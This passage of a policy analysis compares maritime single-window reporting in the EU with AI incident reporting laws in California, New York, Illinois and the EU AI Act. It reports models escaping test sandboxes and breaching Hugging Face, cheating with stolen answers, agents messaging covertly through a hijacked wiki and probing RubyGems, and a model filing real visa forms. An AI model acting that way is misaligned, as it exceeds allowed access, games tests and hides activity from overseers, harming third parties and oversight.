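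The identifiers exist before anyone makes a report. A new ship receives its number at registration and a sailor brings a passport aboard, so the agent only has to copy the numbers. Wooden cargo ships and pleasure yachts fall outside the IMO numbering scheme, but the data set has a substitute element for ships without the usual identifiers.

The health declaration has fewer of these advantages. It resembles an AI incident report more than the ship's other documents do, because nobody has registered an outbreak of illness in advance. Some of it still fits into fixed fields, including the date symptoms began and a code for whether the patient is still on board, was evacuated or was buried at sea. IMO provides 256 characters of free text for the nature of the illness.

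The master must also decide whether there is anything to report. Most of the health questions are yes-or-no, and one is whether the master suspects an infectious disease. For ships without a surgeon, a business rule lists grounds for suspicion, such as a fever that lasts several days, a fever with jaundice or unusual bleeding, or severe vomiting not caused by seasickness. A master without medical training can check for these signs but still has to judge whether vomiting is severe.

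## Why Europe's first single-window law did not produce one format

The European Union passed its law on maritime single windows in 2010, more than a decade before the IMO's member governments made them compulsory worldwide. Europe therefore provides the longest test of whether mandating a window is enough.

Directive 2010/65/EU required member states to give ships a single entry point for a number of their declarations. A directive is an EU law that sets a result and lets national governments choose how to achieve it. This one left the list of data, the message formats and the screens to governments, which made different choices. Member states did set up windows, according to the European Maritime Safety Agency's *European Maritime Single Window environment (EMSWe)*. But an agent who had learned one country's window had to learn another for the next country.

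### What the Commission and shipowners found

The European Commission evaluated the directive in 2016 and 2017. It concluded that the law's aims were still relevant but that the law was not effective or efficient enough, according to a summary from the European Parliament. The national windows were not harmonised, and they handled only some of the declarations that ships had to make, so a shipping company could still have forms to file elsewhere.

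According to the same summary, shipping staff spent about 4.6 million hours a year on reporting for just over two million port calls, or a little over two hours per call. BIMCO's later worldwide average, 191 minutes, is higher but of the same order. Without a figure from before 2010, we can't tell whether the directive made things better or worse.

In its impact assessment for a replacement law, the European Commission found that the directive had lacked tools, incentives or requirements for harmonisation. Governments could therefore build windows around their own formats without breaking any rule.

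The Dutch shipowners' association KVNR (2025) goes further and claims that administrative burdens on board have "significantly increased" because states and their ports interpreted the directive differently. KVNR gives no figures, and it was campaigning for the replacement law to take effect quickly. Other new rules may also have added to the paperwork. Still, a badly specified window could easily create work, since a master who used to email the same IMO crew list to every port might now have to copy the names into a different template in each country. KVNR also wanted ships to be allowed to keep submitting the standard IMO forms electronically during the changeover, which suggests its members found those forms easier than some of the windows.

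### Common parts for separate national windows

The replacement is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1239* (2019), which creates the European Maritime Single Window environment (EMSWe). A regulation, unlike a directive, applies directly in every member state, but this one keeps the national windows. Each state with seaports must run one, alone or jointly with other states. The ports' association, ESPO, welcomed that choice in its *Position of the European Sea Ports Organisation* (2018) because it built on systems its members had already paid for.

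The Commission now sets the parts that governments used to choose for themselves:

- The EMSWe data set lists the facts that authorities may require for a port call, with a definition and a format for each.
- The reporting interface module is software that links a shipping company's own system to a national window. The Commission supplies the same module to every state, so a message that works in Lisbon should also work in Gdańsk.
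- The graphical user interface is the website for agents who type in their data or upload spreadsheets. Each state runs its own, but the functions and spreadsheet templates are common to all.
- Shared databases hold reference data on ships, ports and dangerous goods, and a fourth database can store ships' health declarations without the names of the sick. National windows can use the dangerous goods database to check what an agent has entered.

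Users register once for all the national windows, although each state still decides what they may do in its own.

The regulation also applies the once-only principle across borders, which the FAL Convention does not. If the *Ansgar* sails from Sandmouth to a port in another country, and both countries are in the EU, her agent can reuse relevant data from the departure declaration, provided the ship has not called outside the EU on the way.

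Customs data are a partial exception. States need not pass them on for the next arrival unless customs law allows it, and customs declarations join the system only when separate customs software is ready. Under the European Commission's *EU Industrial Maritime Strategy* (2026), maritime operators would gain access to a planned Customs Data Hub in 2032. One gap that the evaluation found in the first law will therefore stay partly open for years.

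### How a state adds a question

Suppose a member state wants every arriving ship to declare whether it is carrying live poultry, but the data set has no element for this. The government must notify the Commission, identify the missing information precisely and state how long it intends to ask for it. The Commission has three months to decide and must give reasons. It must consider safety and the FAL Convention's rule that authorities should request only essential information.

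If the Commission agrees, it amends the data set through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block within two months. Amendments normally take effect only once a year. The state can start asking about poultry when the new element is in both the data set and the reporting interfaces.

A state facing an outbreak of bird flu might need to add a question sooner than that. In exceptional circumstances it can do so immediately, without approval, for up to three months. The Commission may then extend this twice, by three months each time. If the state applies in time to make the question permanent, it can keep asking until the Commission decides. An AI incident format would need a similar emergency route, since a new kind of failure could appear just after the annual revision.

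This procedure controls new data requirements, but national laws already contained many. In 2020 member states had to send the Commission a list of the data that their national laws required. EMSA describes the resulting data set as covering all the information that authorities or port operators might request. The Commission now calculates that a ship may have to report up to 1,200 data elements at EU ports, two thirds of them required by national laws. That would be about 800 national elements, each with a standard definition, but a standard definition doesn't show whether anyone needs the data.

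The common format still helps. A state must accept a submission that contains only the elements it requires, as well as one with extra elements from the data set. A shipping company could therefore send the same file everywhere and let each authority ignore what it doesn't need. But shipowners also want fewer and more uniform questions. *Position Paper on Simplification and Administrative Burden* (2026), from the European shipowners' association ECSA, calls for further harmonisation of the requirements themselves through a new Maritime Digital Act.

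### No compliant window at the deadline

The regulation gave governments six years to prepare before it began to apply on 15 August 2025, when the old directive lapsed. The European Commission's *European Maritime Single Window environment (EMSWe) implementation monitoring survey analysis report* (2025) appeared about ten weeks later. It covers the 22 EU members with seaports, plus Norway and Iceland.

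None of the 24 states expected to have a compliant window in 2025. Eight expected one in 2026 and another fourteen by the end of 2027, while Germany and Greece expected to take longer. Ships could still file electronically through the older national windows, but not in the common format.

| Part of the system | States expecting it in 2025 | In 2026 | In 2027 | After 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete national window | 0 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
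| Reporting interface module | 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Graphical user interface | 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Live connection to the shared databases | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 |

The Commission asked states in three surveys when they expected to be ready. In early 2024, fourteen states expected to be ready by 2025. A year later only two did, and in October 2025 none did. The number expecting to finish in 2027 or later rose from seven to eleven and then to sixteen. Between the second and third surveys, nine states postponed their dates and only Norway brought its date forward.

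Some of the remaining dates are little more than placeholders. Belgium, for example, answered "Q4 2027" but said it did not know when it would be ready. Every state that aimed for 2025 missed it, so some of the later dates will probably slip too.

No newer survey of these states appears to have been published, so it is unclear how many of the eight due in 2026 have finished. In March 2026 the European Commission was still calling on member states to complete the work.

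### Where the time went

Part of the delay began with the Commission. The regulation required it to adopt the data set by 15 August 2021, but it adopted it in November 2022 and published it in February 2023. Specifications for the interface module were due on the same day in 2021, and the ones now in force also date from 2023, according to EUR-Lex's *European maritime single window environment*. The deadline for the national windows did not move, so although the regulation gave governments six years, they had about two and a half to build to a published data set.

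The specifications kept changing. France told the European Commission that it needed more time to adapt to revised message rules. Cyprus worried that changes expected in December 2025, four months after the deadline, would affect software it was already developing. Italy reported that its interface module would have limited functions until an updated message guide, still under discussion, came into use.

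Other delays arose inside national governments. Portugal had trouble completing the technical specifications it needed before inviting bids. Tendering also delayed Greece, and Malta reported administrative and procurement delays. Croatia was still working out the legal basis for cooperation between the bodies with authority at sea, and Spain had to align its law on port dues.

Iceland and Lithuania also had problems with funding. Lithuania's application for EU money received a high score but no grant, so it went ahead with national funds. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2018) estimated an average total cost of €1.15 million per member state from 2020 to 2030. If that was roughly right, the windows were cheap for government software, and the procedures for spending the money may have been a bigger obstacle than the amount.

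A single window also has to deliver data to the authorities that use it. Some Italian authorities were still adapting their systems, and Latvia was struggling to connect its window to customs. In Romania, long-time users of the existing procedures resisted the change. France reported a lack of engagement from the companies that would send the data.

The central databases were ready sooner. EMSA's *2025* records that the agency delivered all the common database services that year. But by the October survey only five states had finished testing their connections, and none was using the databases in a live single window.

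The Commission completed another central piece in June 2026. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1233 specifies the common addressing service, a kind of automatic directory for the national windows. A shipping company's software looks up where a country keeps its current connection details in a central index, then fetches them and connects, so technicians don't have to enter each window's details by hand and update them whenever they change. Each country stores its own details so that a single failure doesn't disable the whole service, according to the recitals quoted in *Innrapporteringstjeneste for det europeiske miljøet for rapportering fra skip* (2026) on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law.

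The service is voluntary for shipping companies and leaves the data set unchanged. Its specifications were due by August 2024 but arrived nearly two years late. Even so, they may have arrived before most countries were ready to use them. Going by the dates in the October survey, only six states expected to have a working interface module by the end of June 2026.

### The order of work for an AI window

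Under the first law, governments built their platforms before they agreed on a common data set. Ports, agencies and software firms then came to depend on the different formats, and the second law had to harmonise systems that were already in use. If several AI agencies opened a joint portal while each kept its own definition of an incident, they would probably have the same problem. They should agree on the data set before building the portal.

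ESPO similarly argued in 2018 that the new law should concentrate on harmonising data definitions and data sets. The ports stood to benefit, because common definitions would let them keep their existing systems. But the directive's history supports their argument, and the EU faces the same choice again in its dispute over cyber incident reports.

In Europe, single windows without a common data set did not produce a common format. There is not yet evidence that a common data set solves the problem, because no state had a compliant window when the Commission last asked.

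The maritime case gives some idea of how long the work can take. Most states now expect to finish in 2027, seventeen years after the directive. About eight of those years passed before the Commission proposed a replacement for it. A legislator could avoid some of the later delay by counting the deadline from the publication of the final specifications, instead of setting a calendar date that stays fixed when the specifications are late.

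An AI window should be quicker to set up because it would have far fewer systems to connect. Europe has to link 24 national windows to customs, border, health and port systems, and to the software of shipping companies and agents. Few companies train models above a threshold like California's. A new AI incident office might have no old database to replace, and it could start with a secure web form instead of an interface module. That would remove most of the testing between computer systems, and the office could train everyone who files reports in an afternoon.

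This would not remove the legal and administrative delays. Croatia would have needed its agreement between authorities even if it received few ships, and Portugal would have had to write a specification before inviting bids. Montenegro's system was small, but took about nine years to reach a signed contract. The number of laws a report must satisfy may matter more than the number of computer systems. If one developer owes reports to three agencies under three statutes, connecting the agencies' systems might take a few weeks, but three legislatures might have to amend their statutes to give "incident" the same meaning in each.

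## Which AI incidents must be reported, and to whom

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), all three laws define the term identically. The European Union's AI Act covers a "serious incident", which it defines differently.

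With four such laws, several authorities may well want the same facts about one event, which is the argument's first premise. The third premise, that developer and authority can both tell when a report is due, is harder to satisfy. In 2026 several companies' AI models broke out of tests and reached other organisations' systems, and lawyers disagreed about whether the developers had to report these incidents.

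### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Suppose a developer tests a model on computers that are meant to be cut off from the internet, but the barrier has a gap. The gap is a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm. If the model gets through and an engineer stops it before it reaches anyone else's computers, the event is a near miss. If the model damages another company's systems before it is stopped, the incident has caused actual harm.

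Wei and Heim list seven choices in designing a reporting system, including how far a risk must develop towards harm before anyone reports it. An office that collects near misses can learn of a weakness before it hurts anyone, but it will also receive more reports, many of them about events that would never have caused harm.

According to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (Karathanasis, 2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions of AI incidents and related terms in May 2024. The European Commission (2025) says in draft guidance that it wants reporting under the AI Act to align with the OECD's framework where possible. But the Act requires reports only once harm has occurred.

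### The reporting duties

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports under that act go to the state's Department of Financial Services, as Davis Polk explains. Illinois followed on 6 July, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law's 72-hour deadline matches New York's.

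The AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's term for the most capable models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their reports go to national authorities, according to Freshfields.

A voluntary code of practice specifies, in days, the deadline that Article 55 leaves vague. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives limits of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, gives limits of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

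| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable police or public safety authority | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
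| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
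| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | Unclear |

Sources disagree about when the Illinois reporting duty starts. MeriTalk cites a press release from the governor that gives 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to put it a year later. An engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the 2028 date to the rules on published safety frameworks and audits. Its section on incidents has no start date of its own, so the earlier date is more likely.

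It is harder to say when Article 73 will take effect because the EU has postponed some of its rules for high-risk systems. For example, the requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights now applies from 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Reporting under Article 73 may in practice start on the same date, since it concerns the same class of system.

The state reporting duties cover every frontier developer, including those too small for the extra rules that begin at $500 million in annual revenue. California and Illinois encourage developers below the compute threshold to report but do not require it.

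California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already has an online portal for AI incident reports. Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites developers and members of the public to submit reports there in confidence. Large developers also use the portal to send the office periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they run internally.

There seems to be no public count of the incident reports the office has received. Its first annual summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

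### What the definitions cover

In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a critical safety incident is any of these:

- **Interference with model weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
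- **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In California, only deception by a model can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If a criminal group copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them to injure anyone, the developer would probably not have to report the theft to the state. A developer could also lose control of a model for a week without having to report it, if the model didn't injure or deceive anyone.

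The EU defines incidents by the harm they lead to rather than by what the model did. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

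The two definitions overlap on deaths and very large losses but differ elsewhere. If a hiring system unlawfully rejected women, that could be a serious incident in the EU, but it would fall well outside California's definition. California would require a report if a model deceived its developer and revealed a catastrophic risk, while the AI Act would require one only if harm followed.

In the EU, a near miss does not by itself have to be reported. According to act legal, however, the Commission's template for Article 55 reports includes data on near misses, so a developer reporting a serious incident may also have to describe earlier near misses.

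### One death, five offices

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer learns that it has lost control of a frontier model and that a person has died as a result. If the danger continues, the developer must warn the police or another public safety authority by Tuesday. The New York and Illinois deadlines both fall on Thursday. If the EU duty also applies, the developer has until 11 March under the code of practice to tell the AI Office. California's deadline is 16 March. Five offices, two of them in Illinois, would then receive reports of the same death, not counting the police or other public safety authority.

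The first premise therefore holds for an event this serious, but the duplication differs from a ship's. When the *Ansgar* calls at Port Ellery, the offices that require its details all belong to one country, and the ship must be there for the requirements to apply. The California and Illinois texts cover any critical safety incident pertaining to a developer's frontier models, whether or not it happens in the state. One incident can therefore require reports to several governments, but to only one or two offices in each.

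A maritime single window joins the offices of a single government. A similar window for AI incident reports would not reduce a developer's filings in California, and would remove one copy of a report in Illinois. Most of the repetition would be between jurisdictions, which the maritime treaty's once-only principle does not cover.

Article 73 is closer to the maritime pattern, in which many offices apply one law. Reports go to the authority of each country where the incident occurred, so a medical system that fails in six countries could require six reports. The authorities may also hear about the same incident from several firms. Freshfields explains that an organisation using a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours.

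US state legislation offers a partial remedy for duplicate reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's own, and developers can then follow that rule instead. New York's law also lets a state office approve federal alternatives. The engrossed Illinois bill would require the state to designate equivalent federal rules, but only if they include independent audits. These provisions cover only federal rules, so reporting an incident to New York would not satisfy the duty to report it to California.

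No federal statute on frontier AI incidents exists yet for the states to designate. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for notifying federal officials. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

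*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three larger proposals before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. It is unclear what incident reports they would require. If the new regulator required its own report, it would be a sixth recipient in the example above, unless the states accepted the federal rule in place of theirs. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of an incident before anyone filed a report.

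Another draft, by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would turn the states' approach into a single federal framework and override other state law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. That would remove most duplicate reporting in the United States without a shared platform. Without such a law, the number of recipients may grow, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

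### The Hugging Face event under each law

During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been injured, and the losses were far below a billion dollars, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each of that category's conditions.

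They think the models may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because the models tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But the models may simply have been using every means they could find, and the public record did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The next condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills in a controlled setting, and the attack on a real company went beyond that.

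The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena accept that better hacking skills raise the potential for disaster, but so do most other model improvements. The event caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties in the statute. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, though the governor of Illinois had signed his state's ten days before Hugging Face's announcement. Both states use California's definition, so the same event in 2027 would raise the same doubts in all three states.

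OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the incident. Whether it had to depends partly on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption and the wording of Article 55 probably put the event outside the reporting duty.

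According to MLex (2026), however, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear how the Act treats a contained test that ends up affecting real systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this event was reportable but that future ones may not be. Whether an event is reportable could depend on which models were involved. Arnold and Llerena identify one of the two models in this event as GPT-5.6 Sol and describe the other as unreleased. If Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI might have had to report its involvement even if the exemption covered the unreleased research model. The case for requiring a report would be weaker if only an unreleased model had escaped.

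Article 73 is unlikely to apply to a research model under test. Even if the Act covered the models, the event would have to count as a serious incident, and the closest outcome in the Act's definition is probably serious harm to property. The code of practice fits better because it has a deadline specifically for cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it.

The most serious AI incident of the summer therefore led to one known formal report, to one authority, so a single window would not have reduced the number of reports OpenAI filed.

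### Noticing an incident and judging it

Before an AI incident can be reported, someone has to notice it, trace it to a particular model and decide whether it meets the legal definition. A ship's arrival is easier to report because it is usually scheduled days ahead and the harbour master can see the ship at anchor.

A reporting deadline of 72 hours or 15 days after discovery does not start until the developer discovers the incident. In July, OpenAI became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

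Two more OpenAI cases emerged in September. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and made about 18,000 posts over two months, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reports that outside researchers discovered the activity, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught. Independent security researchers also found that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May.

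Deciding whether an incident must be reported can be as difficult as detecting it. In the RubyGems case, the researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

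Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the EU duty narrowly. That is plausible, but if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is accurate, the event caused no serious harm and no report was due. Under the researchers' account, it is less clear that no report was due, although a failed attempt might still be only a near miss. The dispute is partly about what happened, so a clearer legal definition would not settle it.

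Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case at all. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI, while Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether it was on time. A harbour master could check this for the *Ansgar* by comparing her agent's submission with her arrival.

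California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a developer whose lawyers are still debating whether an event qualifies could argue that it has not yet discovered one. Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. That leaves less room for delay, but the developer must still apply the same difficult definition.

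The third premise fails for now because the authority usually can't see the event, the developer may miss it too, and people who know the same facts can disagree about whether it must be reported.

Arnold and Llerena object that the state definition makes reporting depend on facts that often only an investigation can establish, such as whether an event involved deception or shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A report is supposed to supply the information for that investigation. They would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient but not necessary grounds for a report. Other grounds might include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safeguards.

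A high threshold does keep the number of reports manageable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt required its own report, an emergency office could receive thousands that it had no staff to read. Arnold and Llerena propose sorting reports by urgency. Developers would report a few severe events immediately, sometimes with only a short notice, and send details after dealing with the problem. They could report less urgent events in periodic summaries, which, like port calls, have dates that both sides know in advance.

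They would also let an agency adjust the list of reportable events by regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier*, an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, Bailey (2026) defends mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The same reasoning supports an adjustable list, since a definition California wrote in 2025 did not cover an escape that caused real damage the following July.

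AI incident rules could follow the example of the ship's health declaration, for which the master checks for warning signs listed in the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations and does not have to diagnose an infectious disease. An AI authority could likewise require a report whenever a model under test contacts an outside system without permission. The developer might be able to tell from logs whether this had happened, and would not have to decide what the model intended or how much it had increased the risk of catastrophe.

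Such a trigger would have covered the Hugging Face event, the visa form case that Hoefer describes, and probably the wiki. In the visa case, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the episode had not compromised its systems, but Anthropic still reported it to the government.

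As the visa forms also show, a trigger based on outside contact would produce many reports of events that did no damage. The developer would still have to monitor its tests closely enough to detect the contact. But the developer and the authority would have less to argue about once both had the logs.

### What changed after July

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Its proposed test for such an incident was "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

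OpenAI's amendment would close the gap exposed by its best-known incident, the Hugging Face event, by covering it without requiring evidence of deception or a risk of catastrophe. The word "could" might also bring in some near misses. The amendment would probably leave out the visa applications, which bypassed no security controls, and might leave out the wiki, unless the site held confidential information. Whether it covered the RubyGems case would depend on whose account was right.

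In September, OpenAI disclosed more cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breakouts soon after the Hugging Face event, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

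GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies those firms' agents had breached. GovAI sees this as evidence of gaps in the existing reporting duties. Reports to California and the AI Office are confidential, so regulators may know more than the public does. But the authorities' own statements show that California considered the Hugging Face event outside its mandatory reporting rules and that the AI Office had no formal report on RubyGems.

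California began to revise its approach in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the state's recommendations to expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards and give the state the power to order an emergency shutdown of a model. The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments. Its summary does not define which additional incidents would have to be reported, and the legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law.

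Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after such breakouts. The European Commission had meanwhile gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response.

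## Putting an AI incident into a standard report

The argument's second premise is that the facts of an AI incident fit fixed fields. The standard formats for reporting bank outages, drug reactions and data-centre break-ins test this premise better than a ship's crew list does, because these events, unlike a port call, are unexpected.

### Standard formats for unplanned events

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* in 2025 for reports of cyberattacks, payment failures and other operational incidents at financial firms. FIRE has 87 items, and authorities may leave out 39 of them.

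The coded items include the type of incident, how the firm discovered it, how far its effects spread and what caused it. There are five types of incident, such as a data breach or a financial theft, and 27 specific causes. The title, the description, the actions taken and the lessons are free text, and a long text field can hold 65,535 characters.

FIRE has separate fields for an event and its cause. Many existing forms mix the two in a single list, so a firm might have to choose between "phishing", which is a way of getting into a system, and "data breach", which is what happened once someone got in. With FIRE, the firm can report the data breach on the first day and add the phishing when it has traced the attack.

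The designers expected more than 80% of the items to need little or moderate effort. The others took several rounds of workshops between authorities and firms. The Financial Stability Board (2025) reduced the number of items after a public consultation. The project took 18 months, which suggests that experts can agree on a data set for unplanned events fairly quickly. The project does not yet show that the format works in practice, because no authority has to adopt it and the board will not review experience with it until 2027.

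Drug regulators have used a standard format for much longer. Companies and authorities exchange reports of suspected side effects in E2B, a format from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together regulators and the drug industry. E2B has coded fields for the patient's sex, the outcome and the reasons for calling a reaction serious, such as death or a stay in hospital. The reaction gets a code from MedDRA, a medical dictionary with tens of thousands of terms. E2B keeps the reporter's own words for the reaction alongside the code, and a long free-text narrative describes the course of the case.

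E2B treats cause as a matter of opinion. A report lists the suspected drugs and can include several assessments of whether each one caused the reaction. Each assessment gives its source, method and result. If a patient took three medicines and had a stroke, the same report can include conflicting assessments from the doctor and the manufacturer of which medicine, if any, caused it.

The newest formats are for cyber incidents. In May 2026, EU member states, the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, agreed on common templates for reports under NIS2, the EU directive on network and information security. The European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026) announces a plan to make the templates mandatory in every member state but does not list their fields. *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates* (2026), a commentary by the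 law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the level of detail is not yet known.

Existing forms give some idea of how the NIS2 templates might divide coded fields from free text. The Dutch form, NCSC-NL's *Report an incident form*, requires companies to say whether they suspect an unlawful or malicious act. A second report covers the incident's severity, its consequences and any technical traces of damage.

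ENISA (2026) explains every field on the reporting platform for the Cyber Resilience Act, a related law that covers makers of digital products. The manufacturer selects the type of notification, the countries concerned and whether it suspects a malicious act ("yes", "no" or "unknown"). The manufacturer then describes the nature, severity and impact of the incident in free text, with up to 4,000 characters for each. The root cause field allows only 255 characters for a classification and a short explanation.

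### The existing AI formats

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the 29 criteria of the OECD's format. They began with 88 criteria from four existing schemes, kept the ten that appeared in at least three of them, and added 19 they considered essential.

Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are optional. A report can therefore be complete without identifying the AI system, whereas a general declaration includes the ship's name.

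This makes sense for a framework that lets anyone report, because someone refused a bank loan may not know which software made the decision. A developer does know which model it is reporting, so an authority that used the framework for a legal duty to report should make more of the criteria mandatory, which the framework allows.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft template for Article 73 reports. California's SB 53 requires the state's reporting mechanism to include only four items, far fewer than the Commission's template.

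| Subject | OECD framework | EU draft template for high-risk systems | California's legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Title and description in free text, mandatory | Free text on what went wrong, the effects and the likely causality | A short and plain statement |
| When | Date of first known occurrence, optional | Dates of the incident, its detection, the provider's awareness that it was reportable, and the report | Date of the incident |
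| Which system | Name and version in free text, optional | Name, EU database number, model, software version, serial number and others | Nothing |
| Severity and harm | Six levels of severity and eight types of harm, mandatory; amount of harm, including deaths and injuries, optional | Eight classes of serious incident | Reasons the incident qualifies |
| The system's part in it | Seven options with free text, mandatory | Root causes in free text, in the final report | Whether it involved internal use of the model |
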